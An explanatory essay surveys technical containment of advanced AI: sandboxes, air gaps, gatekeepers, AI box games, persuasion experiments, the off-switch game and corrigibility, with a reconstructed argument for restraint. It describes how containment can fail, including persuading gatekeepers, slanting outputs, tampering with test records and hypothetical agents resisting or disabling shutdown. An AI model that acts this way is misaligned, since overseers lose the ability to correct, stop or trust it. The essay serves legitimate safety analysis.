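# Why technical containment of advanced AI is doubtful, and what that implies for the moral case for restraint

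## What containment is, and how the argument from containment to restraint runs

Containment, in AI safety, means preventing an AI system from affecting the outside world except in ways its operators have authorised. Developers use it mainly while testing a new model, before anyone knows how the model will behave, though some proposals would keep a system contained for as long as it is in use. Containment has become more important with the spread of agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human input at each step. A person can decide what to do with a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent with access to a company's computers may delete files before anyone checks its work.

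*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) adds a second condition, that developers must be able to trust what they observe during a test. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) A container that keeps a model off the internet but lets it alter its own test records has failed.

The first main tool is the sandbox, a software environment that limits what a program inside it can read, change or contact. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) gives the example of a game from an unknown developer. If the player runs the game in a sandbox and it turns out to be malicious, it can reach little outside it. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a sandbox as an environment that gives a program only essential permissions and usually no access to the file system or the network.

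An air gap is the physical absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside. An old laptop that a family uses to store photographs, with no internet connection, is air-gapped. Data still has to cross the gap, and TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* entry describes the usual method, which is for someone to copy it to a USB drive and carry it over. An air gap therefore depends on the people who move the data as well as on the lack of a connection.

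A shutdown switch is any way for people to stop a running AI system, from sending a stop command to cutting the power. Like the emergency button beside an escalator, it helps only if somebody notices the trouble in time and the switch still works.

### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it aims at

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), treats these tools as part of a larger "control problem": a developer cannot be sure that an AI system will do what the developer wants, just as an employer cannot be sure of an employee. Bostrom is concerned with superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Good behaviour under observation would not prove that such a system will do what its developer wants. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes the two kinds of remedy Bostrom considers.

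Capability control limits what a system can do, and Bostrom lists four methods. Boxing, which includes sandboxes and air gaps, limits contact between the system and the outside world. Incentive methods set up the system's environment so that it has reason to cooperate, for example with rewards that lose value so quickly that a long-term plot is not worth the risk of detection. Stunting restricts the system's abilities or the information it receives. Tripwires test the system without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a set limit, and a developer may add bait to expose a system that would misbehave.

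These methods tend to make a system less useful. A system that is completely sealed off can't give answers, and one too weak to do harm may be too weak to do its job. Babcock and colleagues grade containment measures by the burden they impose. Light measures burden developers about as much as adopting a software library, medium ones bring noticeable compromises, and heavy ones severely hinder the system's performance or usefulness. Unfortunately, when they wrote, the mechanisms with some prospect of a theoretical guarantee were the heavy ones.

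Motivation selection shapes a system's goals. A developer might specify the goals, limit their scope, have the system work out what people would want on reflection, or start from a mind whose motives are already good. Researchers today mostly speak of alignment, the degree to which a system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. Corrigibility, a system's disposition to let people correct it or switch it off, is a narrower target.

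The two families overlap. A shutdown switch limits what a system can do only while the system leaves the switch alone, which depends on its aims. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) accordingly treats shutdown as the design problem of building agents that stop on request, do not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Without the last condition the problem would be trivial, since a machine that does nothing meets the other two.

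Timing matters for both families because a system that is already superintelligent may have a decisive strategic advantage over people and may then be impossible to constrain, according to a summary of Bostrom's chapter from IEET, a technology-ethics institute. The notes in *Superintelligence 13* describe a further weakness of capability control. Boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to stall a superintelligence without giving anyone a safe way to use its full abilities, and meanwhile a less careful developer may release an unconstrained one. Like slowing down AI research, capability control helps while people look for a better solution but is not itself the solution. According to the same notes, this may be too pessimistic, because a contained system could turn out nearly as useful as a free one, or could help people reach a more stable situation.

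### Why a system might act against its operators

Containment would hardly matter if AI systems reliably did what their makers intended. The failure to do so is misalignment, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out how little the word need imply. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. ("Goal" and "value" here refer to the outcomes that a system's choices tend towards, and imply nothing about feelings.)

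Training can produce misalignment in at least two ways, and Thorstad collects examples of both. First, developers may reward a proxy for what they want, and the system learns to pursue the proxy. One agent, rewarded when there were few *visibly* unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Second, a system may learn a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended goal in other situations. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. These are harmless toy cases. The worry is that nobody would spot larger ones in time, since modern models are hard to interpret and a system with bad aims could have an incentive to hide them.

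Another argument does not depend on any particular mistake in training. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so developers cannot count on a more intelligent system being kinder. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying in operation is the clearest example. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it if it is still running, so it has a reason to keep running even if it does not value survival for its own sake.

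The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, illustrates the point with a chess robot. The robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on the same website, applies this to roboticists who reassure nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the machine. A robot that values only chess places very little value on a future without power, and nothing in its goal counts against harming a person who tries to unplug it.

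Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, puts the idea in mathematical form. A utility function *u* gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses the option with the highest expected *u*. Tarsney draws *u* at random, with no prior bias towards any outcome, to represent ignorance of the agent's final goals. Roughly, a convergent goal is one that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to pursue. For example, suppose that shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent pick among nine others. The best of the ten is equally likely to be any of them, so the agent does better by staying on with probability 9/10, which makes staying on a convergent goal in this case.

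Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains "at least an element of truth" but may predict little, because we often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing its final goals. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Developers do not draw goals at random, so the calculation describes only a default, and much of the dispute is over how far training moves a system away from it.

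Thorstad disputes the inference that an AI system will seek power because power would be useful to it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. An AI system with several goals might likewise forgo power that would serve some of them. A catastrophe also requires that the system seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a far stronger claim than that some power would be useful to it. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. It refused for sensible reasons, which Thorstad takes as evidence that present systems weigh competing aims.

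That last piece of evidence is weak, because a model can give the right reason in a chat and still act otherwise during a long task. The main objection is still a good one. Instrumental convergence gives operators a reason to prepare for a system that resists shutdown, but it doesn't establish how likely they are to encounter one.

### From confined programs to contained AI

The technical problem is older than these worries. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program without it leaking the customer's data to the program's owner. Total isolation would prevent leaks, but Lampson called this "quite impractical", because even a program's ordinary dealings with the operating system can carry a signal. The alternative is to list every channel and block each one. Lampson argued that this was possible in principle, but conceded that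 there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, traces AI confinement back to this note.

Lampson's leaky program carried out a plan that a person had written into it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) considered a prisoner that makes its own plans, and judged confinement "intrinsically impractical". He imagined being locked in a house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. A year of your thinking would take about half a minute of their time, and within a few such years you could surely devise some "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Vinge also doubted that prohibition would work. He argued that automation gives such a large competitive advantage that a law against such machines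 merely ensures that someone else gets them first. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues were more hopeful. No available software met their requirements, but they believed that developers could build a secure container for tests from existing techniques and a few new components. Yampolskiy, one of the three, elsewhere calls secure long-term confinement unlikely and hopes that better protocols will give researchers a little more time.

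### The argument for restraint

If containment only provides more time, one response is restraint, which means deliberately delaying, limiting or not building AI systems that one could build. The following reconstruction of the argument for restraint draws on separate literatures.

1. A capable model that acts against its operators could do catastrophic and irreversible harm.
2. Where the possible harm is of that kind, safety requires safeguards of very high reliability.
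3. Containment cannot supply that reliability against capable models.
4. No other safeguard can supply it either, whether alone or together with containment.
5. Exposing other people to the risk that remains is wrong.
6. So developers should not build such models, or should not build them yet.

The argument for restraint is similar in form to a well-known argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Thorstad sets out in six steps: by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful agents; there will be strong incentives to build them; aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive; some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people; this will scale to the disempowerment of all humanity; and that will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's steps are nearly all predictions. The argument for restraint needs only weaker predictions, since premise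 1 is about what a model *could* do, but it adds a standard of safety in premise 2 and a moral claim in premise 5. Thorstad's objection therefore does not undermine premise 1, but it does bear on the size of the risk in premise 5. If the chance of harm is tiny, it takes much more argument to show that imposing it is wrong.

Premise 2 rests partly on how small risks accumulate over repeated runs. Suppose a container holds in 999 runs out of 1,000, and the runs are independent. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. For most technologies that would be tolerable, because engineers can learn from the failure and repair the design, but if the harm is irreversible they don't get a second attempt.

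The theoretical evidence on premise 3 includes a proof that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it is harmless. The practical evidence includes the 2026 incidents in which AI agents being tested broke into outside companies' systems.

The words "together with containment" matter in premise 4 because harm of this sort requires both a model that acts against its operators and a container that fails to hold it. If one model in 100 is dangerously misaligned, and the container fails against one in 100 of those, the combined risk is one in 10,000, much lower than with either safeguard alone. A critic can fairly say that two mediocre safeguards may add up to a good one. But the container's failure rate against misaligned models is hard to estimate, because its record with well-behaved models gives little information about how it would perform against one that was trying to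 escape.

People who accept much of this reasoning still disagree about the conclusion. Omohundro argues that a chess robot would protect itself, but when he asks whether this means nobody should build autonomous systems, he answers "Of course not!" He thinks the field needs a rigorous science of goal-driven systems and an engineering discipline for designing safe goals. An argument map of Bostrom's book from KIT, a university in Karlsruhe, includes the claim that developing superintelligence is too risky. It also includes the opposing argument that society will start to prepare seriously only once research is under way, so an earlier start leaves more time to get ready.

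The conclusion has a strong and a weak version. The strong version holds that restraint is the *only* dependable safeguard. This requires premises 3 and 4 to be true of every possible container and alignment method, and it requires restraint to be dependable, which Vinge denied. The weak version holds that restraint is needed until developers have shown that their safeguards work. It requires only that nobody has shown this yet, and it no longer applies once somebody does. A single breakout from a badly configured sandbox is decent evidence for the weak version but almost none for the strong one.

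Yet the weak version may be harder to satisfy than it sounds. Showing that a safeguard works against a very capable model seems to require testing it on such a model, and Babcock and colleagues point out that the tests needed to find out whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. A developer can start with weaker models and move up in small steps, but each step relies on the guess that a container that held the last model will also hold the next.

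## Sandboxes, air gaps and the people who guard them

Suppose a company tests a new model by having it tidy a spreadsheet inside a sandbox. The model cannot open a file or contact a website by itself. It produces a request, and ordinary software carries it out. Before that happens, the sandbox checks the request against a list of permissions. It allows the model to open the spreadsheet, but if the model tries to send an email, which is not on the list, the sandbox refuses the request and records the attempt. After the test, staff read the record, take the finished spreadsheet and wipe the machine.

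A sandbox works only if the company using it can trust several things that it didn't make and can't easily check. The sandbox program, the operating system underneath it and the chips underneath that must all be free of exploitable flaws. When Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2016, researchers were still finding flaws in the leading sandboxes and virtual machines (a virtual machine is a simulated computer running inside a real one). Graphics processors, which do much of the computing for AI, shared memory with the host machine but lacked the protections of ordinary processors. The particular flaws will have changed since then, but users of a sandbox still have to trust a great deal of code.

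The company must also trust its staff to write the list correctly. If they permit internet access by mistake, even a flawless sandbox will allow it. Misconfigured test environments contributed to the 2026 incidents.

Babcock and colleagues want developers to fit tripwires that the model can neither remove nor inspect in detail, and to restore the hardware completely after each test, so that results stay trustworthy. Developers should also be able to rerun a test and get the same result, because otherwise they can't study odd behaviour.

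A model need not be hostile to escape containment. Babcock and colleagues imagine a very capable agent whose only goal is a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already used bugs in the game to skip levels and reach scores impossible in normal play. The agent would treat a bug as just another feature of its world. If a bug gave it access to the computer running the game, where it could raise the score further, its goal would give it no reason not to use that access.

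The sandbox also has to let out the finished spreadsheet, because the company ran the test to get it. If the model has altered a figure so that a profitable shop appears to lose money, the company may close the shop. The model will then have affected the outside world without breaking any of the sandbox's rules. Every useful output is a way for the model to influence the outside world, because using an output means letting it change what somebody does.

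Narrowing the channel helps less than one might expect. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, but twenty of them can pick out one possibility among 2<sup>20</sup>, or just over a million. Even one bit can matter a great deal if the question is whether a bridge is safe to open. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) borrows a fictional example from the novelist Stanisław Lem, in which an AI system changes the recipe for toothpaste because it has calculated that the new recipe will slowly lower human fertility and so relieve the strain on the environment. The system does this without escaping, because people take its advice.

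### What an air gap adds

An air gap removes the connection to outside networks, so a wrong entry in a permissions list or a flaw in the sandbox program no longer puts the model online. For a large model, the gap has to surround every machine the model runs on, which may mean a whole data centre.

An air gap still leaves several risks. Babcock and colleagues point out that developers may create unplanned connections to get round a technical problem and finish their work. Electronic equipment also gives off radio signals, which can carry information, and the technology for suppressing them is mostly military. An air gap doesn't stop a model from tampering with test records or with the hardware on its own side of the gap. The model's results also have to come out, and if an employee carries a spreadsheet across on a USB drive, any false figures in it come too, as they would by email.

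### What several layers are worth

Since no single barrier is good enough, Babcock and colleagues recommend defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can hold when another fails. In their design, a model must break an inner layer before it can attack an outer one, and alarms in the outer layers give staff a chance to stop it before it breaks those too.

The appeal of this is easy to see in numbers. Suppose a container has three layers and each fails once in 100 trials. If the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one layer makes the failure of the others no more likely, then all three fail together with probability

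1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

Three mediocre layers have made a very good container. But now suppose that one event in every 1,000 trials defeats all three at once, as a stolen master key would open three locks on the same door. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The total becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001,

or about one in 1,000. The container is a thousand times worse than the first calculation suggested, although no individual layer has changed much. Extra layers no longer help either. With two layers the total would be about 0.0011, so the third layer has removed less than a tenth of the risk. Making every layer ten times better would barely move the figure. The only way to improve this container substantially is to find the common cause and remove it.

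The layers of a real container can fail together for many reasons. They may share an operating system, a settings file or an administrator. The model itself can also be a common cause of failure. Turchin notes that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to multiplying many small probabilities together in this way, and suggests a reason: a powerful enough agent may get through every stage, or find one route that avoids them all. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that a model is far more capable than its developers believe, and that such a model could defeat every layer. The developers' misjudgment is then the common cause, and the layers' measured failure rates don't account for it because the developers tested the layers on weaker models.

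Repetition is the other difficulty. The earlier sum for 1,000 runs is one case of a general rule: if each independent run fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *p* is one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure in a million runs is 1 − 0.99999<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 99.995%, and there would be ten failures on average. To keep the total risk over a million runs down to 1%, *p* would have to be about one in 100 million. Testing could hardly establish such a low rate. By a standard rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so the developer would need some 300 million test runs without a failure.

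The near-certainty in this example depends on the runs being independent, and they may not be. Suppose a container has one chance in 100,000 of having a fatal flaw and is otherwise perfect. Its chance of failing is one in 100,000 whether it is used once or a million times, because the flaw is present either in every run or in none. So dependence between runs can make a container safer than a calculation that assumes independence suggests, although dependence between layers makes it less safe. Most real containers probably fall somewhere between fully independent and fully dependent runs, with flaws that only certain tasks bring out. Still, anyone who quotes a tiny risk per run should also estimate how many runs there will be.

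### Turchin's model

Turchin bases a containment scheme on the safety engineering of nuclear power stations. A reactor's design makes a runaway chain reaction difficult. If one begins anyway, control rods drop in to stop it. Other systems cool the reactor and put out fires. If all of that fails, a concrete building and an empty zone around the plant limit the damage. Turchin points out that Chernobyl lacked several of these protections, including the concrete building, and that at Fukushima the spent fuel pools were inside the reactor building, so trouble in the reactor spread to them. Fukushima's layers of protection were not independent enough.

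The AI version also has four levels:

1. Developers choose a design and goals that are as safe as possible.
2. They limit the system's abilities, particularly its ability to improve itself, and install circuit breakers that shut it down at the first sign of a "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for the moment when a system begins to act against its owners.
3. They isolate the system from the outside world.
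4. They prepare emergency measures for a system that has already got out.

Isolation comes late in this list, and Turchin suggests that a box might have only about a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent system. Most of the protection is meant to come from the second level. A system that has just turned against its owners has not yet had time to hide it, so a monitor may have a short period in which to catch it. Turchin concedes that this period might last only a millisecond.

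The article lists more than 50 measures. For one estimate, Turchin takes 30 of them and assumes that each fails nine times in ten. If they are independent, the probability that all 30 fail is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%, so many weak safeguards could be worth combining. But since each use is another chance to fail, Turchin also wants to limit use of the most capable systems. If a system answers only 1,000 questions and each carries a one-in-10,000 risk of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster is about 90%.

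Turchin concludes that many measures together have a fair chance of holding an AI system of roughly human ability, but probably could not hold a superintelligence. Turchin therefore argues that they should be used to stop a human-level system from becoming superintelligent. A system equal to about ten people working together might be safe to operate, while one equal to more than 1,000 would break most of the defences. Turchin calls the lower figure a "rather intuitive bet".

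The 4% also rests on an assumed failure rate, and small changes in that rate matter a lot. If each measure fails 95% of the time instead of 90%, the combined failure rate rises from 4% to 21%, and at 99% it is 74%. The calculation also assumes that the measures fail independently, which is doubtful here because many of them end with an alarm that the same few operators have to understand and act on. A reactor is also easier to contain in one respect, since an advanced AI may work out how it is being contained and uranium cannot. I think the ranking from any such model is more reliable than the numbers: several different safeguards are better than one, and they are worth most against systems that cannot understand them.

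### The gatekeeper

Staff need to get results out of a container and make changes to it, so somebody always has the authority to open it. In every design, this gatekeeper can defeat the sandbox, the air gap and the alarms all at once by choosing to open the container.

One response is to limit the system to conversation. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions, and finds that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. An oracle may still have a reason to seek more than its box allows, since extra computing power or control over the questions could help it to answer well. It might also slant its answers to serve some other aim. Bostrom's partial remedy is to build several oracles that differ slightly in their code and information, and to show people an answer only when all of them agree.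 This is defence in depth again, and it has the same weakness, because oracles that learned from much the same data could easily agree on the same wrong answer.

An oracle also has to talk to someone. In 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing with people who believed they could refuse to release an AI whatever it told them, and he turned the dispute into a game. One player plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, and they talk by text for at least two hours. The AI player may lie but may not offer real money or make real threats. It wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to let the AI out. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including flat refusal, as long as the conversation continues. Afterwards the players reveal only the result, unless both agree to reveal more.

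Yudkowsky played the AI in two games that year, promising one gatekeeper $10 and the other $20 if they kept him in. Both let him out. *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, for stakes of up to thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Three wins in five games is a startling result when the other side can win by repeating the word "no". But the sample is so small that, even if the games were drawn at random from all possible games, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 15% and 95%. The games were not random, since Yudkowsky chose his opponents and decided when to stop. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

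Other people's games add a little evidence. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, but says AI wins are the exception and that he knew of only one other person who had won as the AI. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes giving in to a housemate after a game that ran well past two hours. One reader, who had won as gatekeeper, wondered how many unremarkable wins like that go unreported. Another was so sure he would hold out that he offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000.

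The secrecy makes the games harder to assess. Yudkowsky keeps the transcripts private because he thinks readers would say that they would not have fallen for that particular argument, and miss that another might have worked on them. But without transcripts, nobody can rule out that a gatekeeper gave in to make a point about AI safety, or because nothing real was at stake. One forum member did read the log of Tuxedage's win and confirmed that the players kept to the rules. The games are decent evidence that a person can persuade a forewarned gatekeeper to give in, but they give no usable estimate of how often this would happen, and they involve no AI.

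### Trials with real AI systems

Researchers have since measured how well AI systems persuade people, with thousands of participants rather than five. The early results were mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes an experiment planned for 750 quiz takers and 300 human persuaders, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. As its title indicates, the models were in some conditions more persuasive than people offered a reward for succeeding.

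*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, is much less ambiguous. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with the change among people who had chatted about something neutral. In the first two experiments, AI moved people about 14 points. Its lead over each group of human persuaders was as follows:

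| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching against the AI | 43 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. Four of them were former world champions. In the fourth experiment, AI and professional fundraisers each asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

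The participants most like a gatekeeper were those who began by opposing the policy. After talking to AI, 48% of them ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who had talked to the various groups of humans. Unlike a gatekeeper, they had no duty to resist, and most people care less about their rating of a policy than about keeping a dangerous machine locked up. But a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and a gatekeeper might talk to the same system every working day.

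Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effects mostly wore off. When they contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That is a serious limitation for an election campaign, but it offers little protection against an AI persuading its gatekeeper, who has to stay persuaded only long enough to let it out. The gatekeeper who released Tuxedage no longer stood by the decision after some thought, but a real system would have escaped by then.

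More encouragingly, AI's lead seems to come from the volume of text it produces. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An operator could easily impose the same limits on a contained system. This would remove the part of the advantage that no human can match, but the system would still not be harmless, since the coached debaters themselves moved people by nearly ten points.

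Gatekeepers would have trouble relying on their own sense of when a system is misleading them. Participants' suspicions that their partner had made things up were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. Counting manipulative phrases may not work either. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave the model a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a riskier investment. In one condition they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in another not to deceive. A comparison group read information cards.

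In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when the researchers had asked for them, and 8.8% did when they had not. Yet the two versions changed people's views about equally, and both changed them more than the cards did. So a monitor that looked for manipulative language would have flagged the first version far more often, but its flags would not have shown which version had more effect. On health, though, the version without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Akbulut and colleagues also found large differences between India and the other two countries, and warn against assuming that results from one place hold elsewhere.

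The obvious precaution is to have more than one gatekeeper. Turchin proposes that no one person should be able to authorize a system's release, that operators should discuss its messages as a group, and that delays should give them time to think. He compares this with aviation, where pilots make several mistakes an hour but a second pilot and other safeguards catch nearly all of them. The comparison holds only to the extent that the operators' mistakes are independent. Operators who read the same persuasive message may well make the same mistake, whereas two pilots seldom misread the same dial at once. Yudkowsky suggested running the box game with a committee of gatekeepers but left that to others.

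### Safety against usefulness

All these precautions make a system less useful, and Turchin thinks that a really well isolated one would be good for little except abstract mathematics.

A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so people can use the proof without trusting the system that wrote it. Isolation limits a system's usefulness least when its answers are valuable and easy to check. But most paid work requires the same permissions that create the risk. An assistant that handles someone's email has to read the email and send replies, and one that fixes a company's software has to change the software.

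Rationing questions has the same problem. Turchin's 90% chance of safety applies to 1,000 questions in total. At the same risk per question, a service that answered a million would cause about 100 disasters on average. Turchin also estimates that a full containment scheme might occupy hundreds or thousands of people for years and cost billions of dollars, and doubts that anyone will build one during an AI race.

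Owners tend to open the box themselves. Datawitch remarks that OpenAI and Google gave their systems internet access within months of launching them, and a reader of the same post asks how else companies would pay for the research. These are forum comments, not a study of company decisions, but anyone who has used an AI product that searches the web can confirm that companies do give these systems internet access. Another reader replies that there is still a gatekeeper, because someone at the company looks at a model's output and decides whether it is fit for release. That person faces the same risk of being misled as the players in Yudkowsky's game, and works for an employer that makes money only if they approve the release.

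## Shutdown switches and the incentive to keep them working

A company can still try to switch off a system after releasing it. This is easy with some systems, and *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. MuZero has no information about its off switch and no way to reach it, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. An agent that reads its operators' email and runs code on their computers may have both the information and the access, and then whether it stops also depends on its goals.

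Thornley argues in *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* that keeping agents from having the means to interfere with their shutdown switches would be difficult and costly. Most research therefore aims to find goals that would give an agent no reason to interfere.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that is considering some action, such as booking a flight for its owner. The action is worth *U* to the owner, and *U* is negative if the owner would be better off without it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the owner, but it is unsure what *U* is. It has three options:

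- It can act at once, bypassing the owner, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the plan and waiting. The owner then either allows the action, which yields *U*, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Suppose the owner judges perfectly, allowing the action when *U* is positive and stopping it when *U* is negative. Deferring then yields whichever is larger, *U* or 0, written max(*U*, 0). Averaged over everything the robot thinks *U* might be, deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E stands for the expected value. Since max(*U*, 0) is never below *U* and never below 0, its average cannot be below the average of either:

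E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without the owner. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to *U* being positive and some to it being negative. The owner's decision gives the robot free information about *U*, which cannot make a sensible decision-maker worse off on average.

Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. The options are worth:

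- acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching off: 0
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, and it needs no special rule against tampering.

Real owners make mistakes. If this one chooses wrongly 20% of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, which still beats acting. But if the robot is 99% sure that *U* is +10, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 0.99 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.2 × 10 = 7.9, so the robot prefers to bypass its owner.

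Let *p* be the robot's probability that the action is good and *e* the owner's error rate. In this example, deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*) and acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1), so deferring is better only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*. The owner has to be wrong less often than the robot expects to be. If the owner errs 20% of the time, the robot does better to act once it is more than 80% sure the action is good.

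That is a problem because more capable systems will usually be more certain, often with good reason. Sometimes bypassing the human is the right thing to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. The dangerous case is a robot that is 99% sure when it should be 60% sure. If it bypasses its owner, it gets 2 on average instead of 4, and it disables the switch in the situation the switch was meant for.

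A flat error rate is also rather harsh on people, who tend to take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build this in, and suppose that the robot's beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is then

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the owner allows an action worth *U*, *π*′ is its slope, and *C* is the event that the owner overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss that interruptions would cause if they were random. The first term is the benefit of their not being random, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the owner's decisions follow the action's real value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error,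 and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Developers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot less sure than its evidence warrants has more reason to keep its shutdown switch working but produces less value, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Their model assumes that the owner's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The model also assumes that the owner knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets each side have information that the other lacks. It shows that giving either side more information can make the AI defer more or less, so better-informed operators do not guarantee a more deferential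 AI.

The largest assumption is that the robot's goal is its owner's good. If training has produced some other goal, the robot learns little about how to achieve it from the owner's wish to stop the robot, and so loses its reason to defer.

### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already raised a problem of this kind in *Corrigibility* (2015). They imagine an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is partly uncertain what produces it. Its programmers assume that if it does something alarming, they can correct it by saying that they are dissatisfied. But the agent is uncertain only about how to satisfy people, not about whether that should be its goal. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist being turned off, because then it could no longer drug people.

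What they want instead is a corrigible system, which meets four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least to report the fault.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

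Soares and colleagues consider corrigibility so important that failure to achieve it seems "sufficient reason to give up on a project, approach, or methodology". This is an argument for restraint, though it applies to particular projects. The requirement is also demanding, since no algorithm can verify corrigibility in every possible system.

Soares and colleagues reject the idea of penalizing the agent for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button, because the agent would still gain from staying on and so would have reason to search for a method the penalties didn't cover. They compare this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread.

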